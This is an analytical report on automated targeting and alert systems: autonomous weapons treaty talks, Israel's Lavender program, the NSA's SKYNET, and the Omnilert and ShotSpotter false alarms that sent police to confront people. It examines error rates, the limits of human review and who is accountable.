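ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armies have used drones that choose their own targets, but only in a few places so far.

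### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The ICRC wants to ban only some autonomous weapons. In August 2026, an official said it considers two kinds unacceptable: weapons whose effects the operators cannot adequately predict, and weapons that target people directly (Al-Monitor, 2026).

For the second kind, the ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine, which also attacks whoever comes near it, in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. States first tried to restrict the mines and later banned them, which the ICRC cites as a precedent in its position paper. The wording would cover an SGR-A1 on an automatic setting, if such a setting ever existed, but not one that fires only on a human's command.

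The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus, which this rule would exclude. The bus might temporarily become a lawful target if an army used it to carry troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

The restriction on objects would have covered the drone involved in the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, because a petrol station is not military by nature. A ban on weapons triggered by people would not have covered it, because it was searching for propane tanks. The drones near Bakhmut would fall under the ban on targeting people if their software was searching for soldiers rather than vehicles or equipment.

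Neither provision was in the draft that government experts discussed in August, although earlier drafts had included the restriction on objects. On 3 December 2026, twelve days after the treaty talks in Geneva ended, a post on the ICRC's blog urged states to return to the idea of a specific ban on weapons that target people.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. They decide by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others prevented any move towards binding rules at the previous review conference, in 2021.

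Support grew after that. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate based on the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. By August 2026, before the final round of expert talks, the coalition counted more than 70, including 66 members of the CCW (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted treaty negotiations to begin before the end of the year.

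The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates met informally to get around its veto.

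In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International describes how the text changed during the week. The account is partisan, but it gives the wording at each stage.

| Stage | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; either a "protocol" or an "instrument" |
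| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A clear majority had backed the first version, and about a dozen states had wanted to finish within a year. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized agreement to negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico, as cited by Stanciuc, that states that wanted a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

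Under the deal negotiators announced, a group of experts will report back in 2028, and the resulting instrument could be binding or optional. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

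The pessimistic view seems closer to the truth. States had already spent three years formulating the elements of an instrument, and under the decision they are to spend two more elaborating one. The decision does commit every member, including Russia and the United States, to keep working on a text, but either country can still refuse to make it binding.

### Who opposes a treaty, and why

About 100 states support legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted them. France and Germany took positions in between, with France suggesting a document with binding and non-binding parts and Germany supporting an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

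The simplest explanation for resistance to the ban is military advantage. ABC News attributes Russian and US resistance to a wish for fewer limits on developing such weapons. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. A strict treaty could also stop South Korea and Israel from ever letting their sentry guns fire without human approval.

Anderson and Waxman argue that a ban would be unworkable because autonomous weapons will arrive gradually regardless of any treaty, and ethically questionable because some will be precise enough to spare civilians. Asaro answers that no technology is inevitable. He points to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which made those weapons harder to produce at a profit and more politically damaging to use, though the bans did not eliminate them.

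Another argument is that the existing laws of war are sufficient if armies follow them. The Geneva drafts that referred to codifying existing law are closer to this view. It is reasonable for weapons whose effects operators can predict. It offers less guidance on a jammed drone, because the rules require attackers to verify their targets and nobody can do so after launch.

After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue one outside the CCW. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s and got a strong treaty, but the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea never joined it. These countries might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would leave the owners of the best-known border guns free to automate them.

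According to Stanciuc, the instrument planned under the CCW will come under international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. It might therefore not cover a police force that put an automatic gun on a peacetime border, although human rights law would still apply. The ICRC's wording would go further by prohibiting the development of such weapons "in all circumstances", so a border force would have none to buy.

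## Lavender: target lists produced by software in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli military program that, according to officers who used it, rated how likely each resident of Gaza was to be a militant. Officers then approved air strikes on people with high ratings, usually while those people were at home. A treaty on weapons that select people without human approval would not cover Lavender, because the program does not control a weapon. Although officers approved every strike, the work they describe closely resembles that of Asaro's imagined operator, who presses a button for each target that appears on a screen.

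Most public knowledge of the program comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked first-hand with AI-generated targets spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. The Israeli army disputes much of what they said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check such claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

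### From known militants to a list of 37,000

In earlier wars the army used the term "human target" for a senior militant whom its lawyers allowed it to kill at home, even with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the person's rank, find their address and find out when they were there. Officers could manage this for a few dozen people. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. A senior officer called B. told Abraham that the army did not know who most of the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them.

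Lavender was meant to identify members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Engineers gave the software data on known members, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave nearly everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Commanders chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

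The army has not published the list of characteristics. In a 2021 book written under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of what such a list might contain, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing one's phone or address. The last two are poor clues during a bombing campaign, when civilians flee their homes and lose or lend their phones.

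The training data caused a further problem. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team counted civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives" in the training data, and also used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on the phone habits of rescue workers will tend to give high ratings to other people who use their phones in similar ways.

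Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, but this number depended on the rating threshold. B. said it changed all the time depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When officers ran out of people with high enough ratings, they lowered the threshold for attacks because their superiors were shouting at them to bring more targets. The software then marked police officers and civil defence staff. The 37,000 figure is therefore not an estimate of Hamas's strength or a count of the dead. B. said the strikes killed thousands of people, but no published figure shows how many of them Lavender had marked.

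### What the 10% error rate measures

At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found it was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. Officers said they had to treat its output almost as an order.

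An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked. The true number could well be higher. Lowering a threshold normally adds less certain cases, so a sample from before the change would understate the errors after it. It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Abraham describes the test at one point as identifying "affiliation with Hamas" and at another as identifying members of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government and police, so a traffic policeman might be counted as a correct identification under the first description but as an error under the second.

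The army also made mistakes harder to discover afterwards. After killing a senior commander, it normally investigated who had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Officers said it dropped this step for junior targets to save time. They often did not know whether the man they wanted was among the dead, let alone whether he had been a militant.

### Finding the marked men at home

Lavender produced names, but the air force needed places to bomb. Several other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered his home. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

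The army chose to strike homes partly because it could easily link each person to a house through surveillance, while finding the same man at a military position took more work. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision.

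An alert could be out of date by the time a bomb fell. Transcend's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a reprint of the investigation, includes one officer's account of a man who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were inside. A second check of the man's location might have prevented this, but better ratings from Lavender could not have.

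Software also estimated how many civilians would be in the house. It took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of people who had apparently left the neighbourhood:

estimated occupants = pre-war residents × share of the neighbourhood still there.

For a house with 10 residents in a half-empty neighbourhood, the estimate was 5. This may be reasonable as an average over many houses, but it is unreliable for any single house. Families tend to leave together or stay together, so the real number was more likely to be 10 or 0. It could also be much higher if relatives had moved in. One officer said his unit had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there. In earlier wars, the army had watched houses to check such estimates, but the officers said it stopped doing so to save time.

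### What an officer could check in 20 seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and processed dozens a day. He listened to the target's voice to check that it was a man's. Neither armed group has women in its military wing, so a woman's voice meant the software had probably made a mistake. If the voice was male, B. could approve the target, subject to the estimate of civilian deaths. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

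The check presumably saved some women's lives, but it could not detect a man who was wrongly on the list. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. These men passed the check because they were men, as did male police officers, militants' male relatives, and men who shared a militant's name and nickname.

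Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. The voice check removes the 20 women. That leaves 980 people, 80 of them wrongly marked, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%. To find the other 80, the officer would need different evidence, such as a recording of the suspect's own voice or a report from someone who knew him.

Another officer defended the short review, saying a junior militant was not worth the time. He said that in war one has to accept the machine's margin of error and the risk of killing civilians. But the army had some choice about how long to spend. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 reviewers working ten hours a day could do it in 37 days. That is a lot of staff time during a war, and intelligence can become outdated while people wait for a review.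 But the army could have struck fewer people and examined each case more carefully, as it had before. Officers told The Guardian that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

B. had a better argument. He trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. Grieving officers may judge individual suspects badly, and a program at least applies the same standard to everyone. But people in the same state of mind set the threshold and decided how many civilians could die.

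Automation bias, which researchers often use to explain weak review, probably played a part here too, since officers stopped doing more thorough checks once they saw that Lavender was usually right. But the army had also told them they did not need to look further. An officer who distrusted the software would have had little time to investigate and no instruction to do so.

### How many civilians the army allowed officers to kill

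Two officers said they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to 5, and then rose again. At 5, his unit struggled to attack because it could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. The army on several occasions approved the killing of more than 100 civilians for a battalion or brigade commander.

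These limits were very high compared with those in other recent air campaigns. Transcend compares them with the limits in the American-led campaign against Islamic State. Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run that campaign, said the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

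The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Someone therefore has to weigh what killing a particular target would achieve against who else would die. Setting one limit on civilian deaths for every junior militant leaves out what each man's death would achieve, since the same limit would apply to a guard and a skilled rocket engineer if both were junior.

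An example helps separate the software's errors from these human choices. One officer, A., said a typical house contained one militant and ten civilians, usually women and children. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and Lavender has wrongly marked the man in 10 of them.

| | Militants killed | Others killed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 houses with a correctly marked man | 90 | 900 |
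| 10 houses with a wrongly marked man | 0 | 110 |

In this example, perfect software would have spared the 110 people in the second row. The other 900 would still have died, because commanders had decided to bomb junior militants at home even with ten other people around them. About 90% of the civilian deaths result from that decision and would not appear in any measure of Lavender's accuracy.

The software still mattered. Officers could not have found thousands of junior militants by the old method, so there would have been far fewer such houses to bomb. Ben Daniel (2026) makes this argument in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, citing an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, when the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, asked why it had not hit 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the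 army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, or more than 400 a day. That total covers all kinds of targets, including buildings, which a different AI system called the Gospel helped to find.

The officers disagree about how long the mass strikes on junior militants lasted. One, E., said they happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved automatic use of Lavender's lists only after about two weeks, and another officer said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking programs some weeks into the war. If E. is right, the most automated period may have been short. According to the officers, the mass strikes had ended by April 2024, partly because of American pressure.

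### The army's reply

The IDF, Israel's military, told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. UPI (2024) reported that a few days later an army spokesman publicly defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about suspected targets. The two accounts differ on several points.

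| | Officers | Army |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | AI that rates how likely someone is to be a militant | A database that brings intelligence sources together |
| Status of the people it lists | Officers treated them as militants | Not confirmed as people the army may attack |
| Review | For junior targets, only a check that the person was male | An analyst examines each target independently |
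| Civilian deaths | A fixed limit for all junior targets | A separate assessment for each strike |
| Bombs | Unguided ones for junior targets | Guided ones in a clear majority of strikes |

Both accounts in the last row could be true, since the army could have used guided bombs in most strikes and unguided ones for junior targets. The army's account of how targets were reviewed mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. The officers also say that their superiors approved the shortcut, which would mean they were not just ignoring a good rule because they were busy.

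The two accounts of what the software does cannot both be right, and some evidence comes from the army itself. Abraham obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that it had first used the system in Gaza in May 2021. He insisted that people made the final decisions, and his system may not have been Lavender, but the lecture is hard to reconcile with the army's claim that it has no system of this kind. The claims about the 20-second review and the limits on civilian deaths depend much more on what anonymous officers said.

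### SKYNET and 55 million phones

The United States tried a similar approach in Pakistan years earlier. SKYNET, a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, used phone records to look for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept published the agency's slides about it in 2015. The software analysed where a phone travelled, whom its owner called, and habits such as swapping SIM cards or often switching the phone off. It scored about 55 million Pakistani phones by how closely their use resembled that of a handful of known couriers.

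The slides give false-alarm rates for a threshold at which the software would miss half of the couriers. One version had a rate of 0.18%. Another, with more training data, had a rate of 0.008%. Almost none of the 55 million users were couriers, so multiplying gives the approximate number of people whom each version would wrongly flag:

55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000

55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400.

Nobody outside the agencies knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the software would catch 500 of them. About 0.5% of the people flagged by the first version would be couriers, and about 10% of those flagged by the second. These figures assume that analysts would follow up everyone above the threshold. They could have had far fewer false alarms by looking only at the few hundred highest scores. The rates are also uncertain because the agency had very few known couriers to test the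 software on.

SKYNET's 0.18% is the share of innocent people whom the software flags, while Lavender's 10% is the share of flagged people who are innocent. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, its false-alarm rate was about 0.16%, nearly the same as that of SKYNET's first version. Yet 90% of Lavender's flags were reportedly right, because militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

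In the slides, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. The high score was a false alarm. A reporter who covers militant groups visits the same places as a courier and calls some of the same people, and an analyst could have learned from Zaidan's broadcasts that he was a journalist.

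There is no proof that a SKYNET score led to any particular drone strike. A high score could have led the NSA only to monitor someone's phone. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that the United States kills people based on metadata, meaning records of calls rather than their content. His statement makes a link plausible, but he was not talking about SKYNET. Zaidan later sued the US government, and in 2018 a judge dismissed his claims because he had not plausibly shown that he was on an American kill list.

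### Evidence since 2024

No independent body is publicly known to have inspected Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In its press release, *Gaza*, the group argued that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on such tools without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result. This legal conclusion depends on how officers used the tools, which an outside group could not observe. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak went further in a September 2026 interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, about an analysis which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

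Suppliers have revealed little about Lavender. In September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft acted because of mass surveillance and did not say that its services had run Lavender.

The largest body of new testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary that premiered in Venice in September 2026. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for the civilian deaths it expects from a strike. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One said he approved hundreds of strikes knowing that families were at home, and that he could hear people talking, praying or watching television. The directors had already published some of the testimony in news reports,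 so the 24 may include some of the six officers from 2024 and should not be counted as entirely separate witnesses.

The army answered that AI tools have never selected targets autonomously and that commanders decide on strikes, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). It also argued that the interviews mainly concern early intelligence work and reveal little about how strikes are approved. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, questions whether the witnesses knew first-hand about the decisions they describe, which is reasonable to ask of anonymous sources. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some witnesses had taken part in final approvals, and that it had checked their accounts against leaked classified documents and investigations of individual strikes.

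The army's answer is also consistent with the practice B. described. A commander who approves a strike after a 20-second check has still made the decision, and the software has not selected the target autonomously in the army's sense.

No court is publicly known to have ruled on a strike that relied on Lavender. Israel had convicted only two soldiers of harming Palestinians since October 2023, according to *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended* (Owen, 2026). Netanyahu has called for an investigation of the people who took part in *NAZA*.

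i24NEWS reports that, as of December 2026, the army had not disclosed how many civilians and combatants were killed in the disputed strikes or how often officers overrode the AI tools' recommendations. If analysts did examine each target independently, they should have rejected many of the men Lavender wrongly marked, and the army's records should show those rejections.

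## Automated gun alarms that sent armed police

Automated gun alarms use cameras to detect guns, or microphones to detect gunshots, so that police can respond quickly. The software controls no weapon, but it brings armed officers to a place where they expect a gunman, and they may have only seconds to discover that the alarm was wrong. Unlike Lavender's reviewers, who had too little time and information to catch most mistakes, reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, caught the software's mistake within two minutes, but police still handcuffed four teenagers at gunpoint.

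### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches video from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County's public schools introduced it in 2023 and had it in every school by the spring of 2024. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes two human reviews. Omnilert's own staff review what the software flags before forwarding anything to the school system, and school safety staff then validate or cancel the alert. The school safety staff are supposed to call the police only if they validate it.

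On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The software flagged an object in his hand and, according to a lawsuit that he and three other students later filed, put the probability that it was a gun at 90%. Omnilert's staff forwarded the image.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of the main events:

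- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued the alert.
- **7:05–7:06 p.m.** Two school safety managers and an official who works with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

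Allen had put the empty bag in his pocket by then, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The lawsuit says officers ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no gun. WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) reports that Allen later said he had wondered whether the officers were going to kill him.

Omnilert first blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated, put more weight on the position and angle of his hand. The object stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip, roughly as someone might hold a pistol.

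### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

The reviewers who cancelled the alert did their job well, but cancelling it did not prevent anyone from calling the police. Fifteen people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department, and the principal was meant to receive such alerts only for information. One person could set off a police response with a phone call, so the cancellation worked only if everyone who had received the picture knew about it.

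The Banner describes the inspector general's account of how the principal missed the cancellation. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the later text cancelling the alert. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

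The resource officer and the precinct could still have checked whether the alert was active. According to the lawsuit, the principal had sent the officer a screenshot of the original footage, which would not show whether the alert had been cancelled. The report that brought officers to the school described a suspicious person with a weapon but did not mention the software, its 90% estimate or the three people who had seen no threat. Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation, so some people in the police department would have had the cancellation while their colleagues were driving to the school.

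Allen and his friends are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The inspector general found no bias in the software because it analyzes moving objects and does not use race. That finding does not answer Davis's question about the principal, or show that the software makes mistakes equally often for everyone. Investigators would need to compare its false alarms across groups of students to determine that.

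### What the company and the schools said and changed

The students' lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County were false positives, but Matthews points out that the inspector general's figures are less simple. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Some of the other forwarded alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so they were not all mistakes.

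Omnilert defends sending so many images to reviewers by saying that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This makes sense as long as a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time, but the one at Kenwood brought armed officers. Even with this policy, the software may miss real guns. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot dead 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. A student injured in the attack is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but did not detect the handgun before the shooter fired. No court has established this.

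Omnilert and the school system at first said that the technology had worked as intended. After the students sued on 17 November 2026, the company apologised to them and their families, but said that the quick cancellation was "exactly why human review matters". The cancellation shows that reviewers can correct the software, but police still handcuffed the students because staff could call them without the reviewers' approval.

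The school system retrained administrators and police in November 2025 and reminded resource officers what to do after hours. It also accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The inspector general could not verify the school system's claim that administrators had been trained in person before the software went live, because the schools produced no attendance records.

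Retraining depends on people remembering the procedure when they think they are looking at a gun. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes a stronger safeguard in which the dispatch system would log cancellations automatically and dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone. Such a check could have stopped the response at 7:17, even with the principal's mistake. The students want the court to bar the county from using the software until it has adequate procedures.

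### How microphones locate a gunshot

ShotSpotter, now sold by a company called SoundThinking, listens for gunfire through microphones spread around a neighbourhood. One microphone cannot tell how far away a shot was, because nobody knows exactly when the gun went off. Two microphones give more information. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so if it reaches microphone A half a second before microphone B, the shot was about 170 metres closer to A:

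distance to B − distance to A = 340 × 0.5 = 170 metres.

The points on a map that fit that difference form a curve. A third microphone gives another curve, and the shot probably came from a place where the two cross. More microphones narrow the location further, and the system also uses the angle at which the sound arrives.

ShotSpotter's algorithm picks out noises that resemble gunshots. An employee whom the company calls an "acoustic expert" then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). The employee is supposed to filter out fireworks, which sound similar. In Chicago, confirmed alerts appeared on officers' phones and on the screens of police analysts, who asked the city's emergency office to send a patrol.

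The listener can catch some of the algorithm's mistakes, but works from the same sound and cannot see the street. Kenwood's reviewers had an easier task because they could look at the boy's hand. Even a correct ShotSpotter alert gives officers only a place, a time and some details of the gunfire, such as the number of rounds. A neighbour who phones the police might be able to add that the gunman drove away or that the people still outside are children.

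### What happened after 50,176 alerts in Chicago

Chicago was ShotSpotter's largest customer, with a three-year contract for $33 million. The city's inspector general examined all 50,176 alerts that the company had confirmed as probable gunfire between January 2020 and May 2021, nearly 100 a day. Police recorded evidence of a gun offence in 4,556 of them (9.1%).

The other 91% were not all false alarms. The data showed no outcome for 8,346 cases, and excluding them raises the share with evidence of a gun offence to 10.9%. Officers may also find nothing after a real shooting, because the gunman has left, nobody was hit, or the cartridge cases are hard to find in the dark. The lack of an emergency call is also weak evidence of a false alarm. The inspector general cited a study of Washington, DC, in which residents reported only about 12% of gunfire incidents.

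The figures therefore cannot show how often ShotSpotter was right, only that an alert seldom led to evidence of a crime, which matters to a city deciding whether the system is worth the money. In PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*, the inspector general's office says that if the police had better evidence for the technology, their own record-keeping was hindering a proper analysis.

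SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replies that the inspector general audited how the police used the tool, not how well it worked, and used incomplete data. Both points are fair. The company also says its system is 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). That claim is hard to check from police records, since a search that finds nothing looks the same whether the noise was a gunshot or a firework. But even if 97% of the Chicago alerts were correct, the other 3% would have sent police to about 1,500 false alarms in 17 months, or roughly three a day.

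Alerts also affected how officers saw whole neighbourhoods. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found 1,056 alerts that led directly to at least one documented stop, and also 1,366 stops in which officers had mentioned ShotSpotter in their reports. Many of the reports it sampled referred to the general number of alerts in the area, not to a particular one. An uncorrected false alarm could therefore help to justify stopping someone weeks later.

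### Two boys and two ShotSpotter alerts

At about 2:36 a.m. on 29 March 2021, a ShotSpotter alert for eight gunshots sent two Chicago police officers to an alley, where they found Adam Toledo, aged 13, and a 21-year-old man. The officers told investigators they linked the pair to the gunfire because it was recent and nobody else was around. One of them, Eric Stillman, had just visited a shooting victim in hospital and thought a rival gang might retaliate.

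Toledo ran and Stillman chased him. COPA, the city's police oversight agency, gives Stillman's account in its *Summary Report of Investigation* (2021). Before he had seen a weapon, Stillman thought from the boy's arm movements that Toledo might be loading a pistol. When Toledo stopped by a gap in a fence, Stillman saw a pistol in the boy's right hand. Toledo tossed it beside the fence and turned round with his hands raised, and Stillman shot him once in the chest, killing him at the scene.

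On 25 January 2024, three Chicago officers answered another alert, probably set off by fireworks, according to the Chicago Tribune's *With ShotSpotter staying in Chicago for the time being, dispute continues* (2024). They saw a boy near a house. COPA says that as one officer got out of the car, there was a loud bang, later found to be fireworks, and the officer fired. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* reports that video shows the boy lighting fireworks and an officer yelling "shots fired". Hochhauser, writing for EFF, says the police initially said they had shot at a man who had fired at them.

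| | March 2021 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the alert | Gunfire | Probably fireworks |
| Did the boy have a gun? | Yes, until just before the shot | No |
| What the officer reacted to | A boy turning round after holding a pistol | A loud bang |
| Result | The boy died | The boy was unhurt |

In Toledo's case, the alarm explains why the officers were in the alley and why they stopped the pair, but not why Stillman fired, since he did so after seeing a real pistol. His expectation of a gunman probably mattered more a few seconds earlier, when he decided to chase the boy alone. The chase left him ten to fifteen feet from someone he believed was armed, with no cover and almost no time to see that the boy's hands were empty. COPA did not uphold complaints that the officers had no grounds for the stop, but it found that Stillman had broken the rules on firing his gun and had not followed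 his training on foot pursuits. Fox 32 Chicago's *Adam Toledo shooting* reports that the county prosecutor declined to charge him.

The alarm is more to blame for the 2024 shooting, because without it the officers would probably not have been looking for a gunman there. An officer could also easily have taken the bang as confirmation of the alert, but if the boy's fireworks caused both, the bang was not independent evidence of a gun. Even so, the officer chose to fire without a gun in sight, and could have taken cover and looked first.

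A more accurate alarm could have prevented the 2024 shooting, but not Toledo's death, because the alert that led to it was correct. The Lawyers' Committee recommends telling officers when a call comes from an AI alert, which might have made the police at Kenwood more cautious. But in Chicago, officers knew they were responding to ShotSpotter alerts, and they fired in both cases. They also needed to remember that the person in front of them might have nothing to do with the noise, and to approach in a way that gave them time to find out.

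Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, announced in early 2024 that the city would stop using ShotSpotter, calling it too expensive, ineffective and potentially prejudicial, according to HuffPost. Without the system, police would also lose its correct alerts. In May 2023, for example, it detected the gunfire that killed Areanah Preston, an off-duty Chicago police officer, on her front lawn. It was a busy night, and officers took more than half an hour to arrive.

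## Border surveillance and deaths in the desert and at sea

Sensors on border surveillance towers detect something, software classifies it, and officers go to look. The towers are unarmed, and no machine makes a decision to kill. Critics argue that the towers contribute to deaths indirectly, because people crossing from Mexico into the United States take longer and harder routes to avoid being seen, and some die on the way. In the Mediterranean, where the European Union watches for boats from planes and drones, critics say officials see people in danger and alert the Libyan coastguard, which takes them back to abuse, when another ship could have rescued them.

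### How the towers find people

In 2014 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) hired Elbit Systems of America to build "integrated fixed towers". The towers had to "detect, track, identify, and classify movement on the border", according to The Architectural League's *Deserted border lands*. *Smart Borders or a Humane World?*, an advocacy report by Aizeki, Boyce and colleagues (2021), counts fifty of them in southern Arizona. Each has radar with a range of nearly 13 miles, and daytime, night-vision and thermal cameras with a range of up to 7.5 miles. The radar can therefore detect movement that is too far away for the cameras to show whether it comes from a person or an animal.

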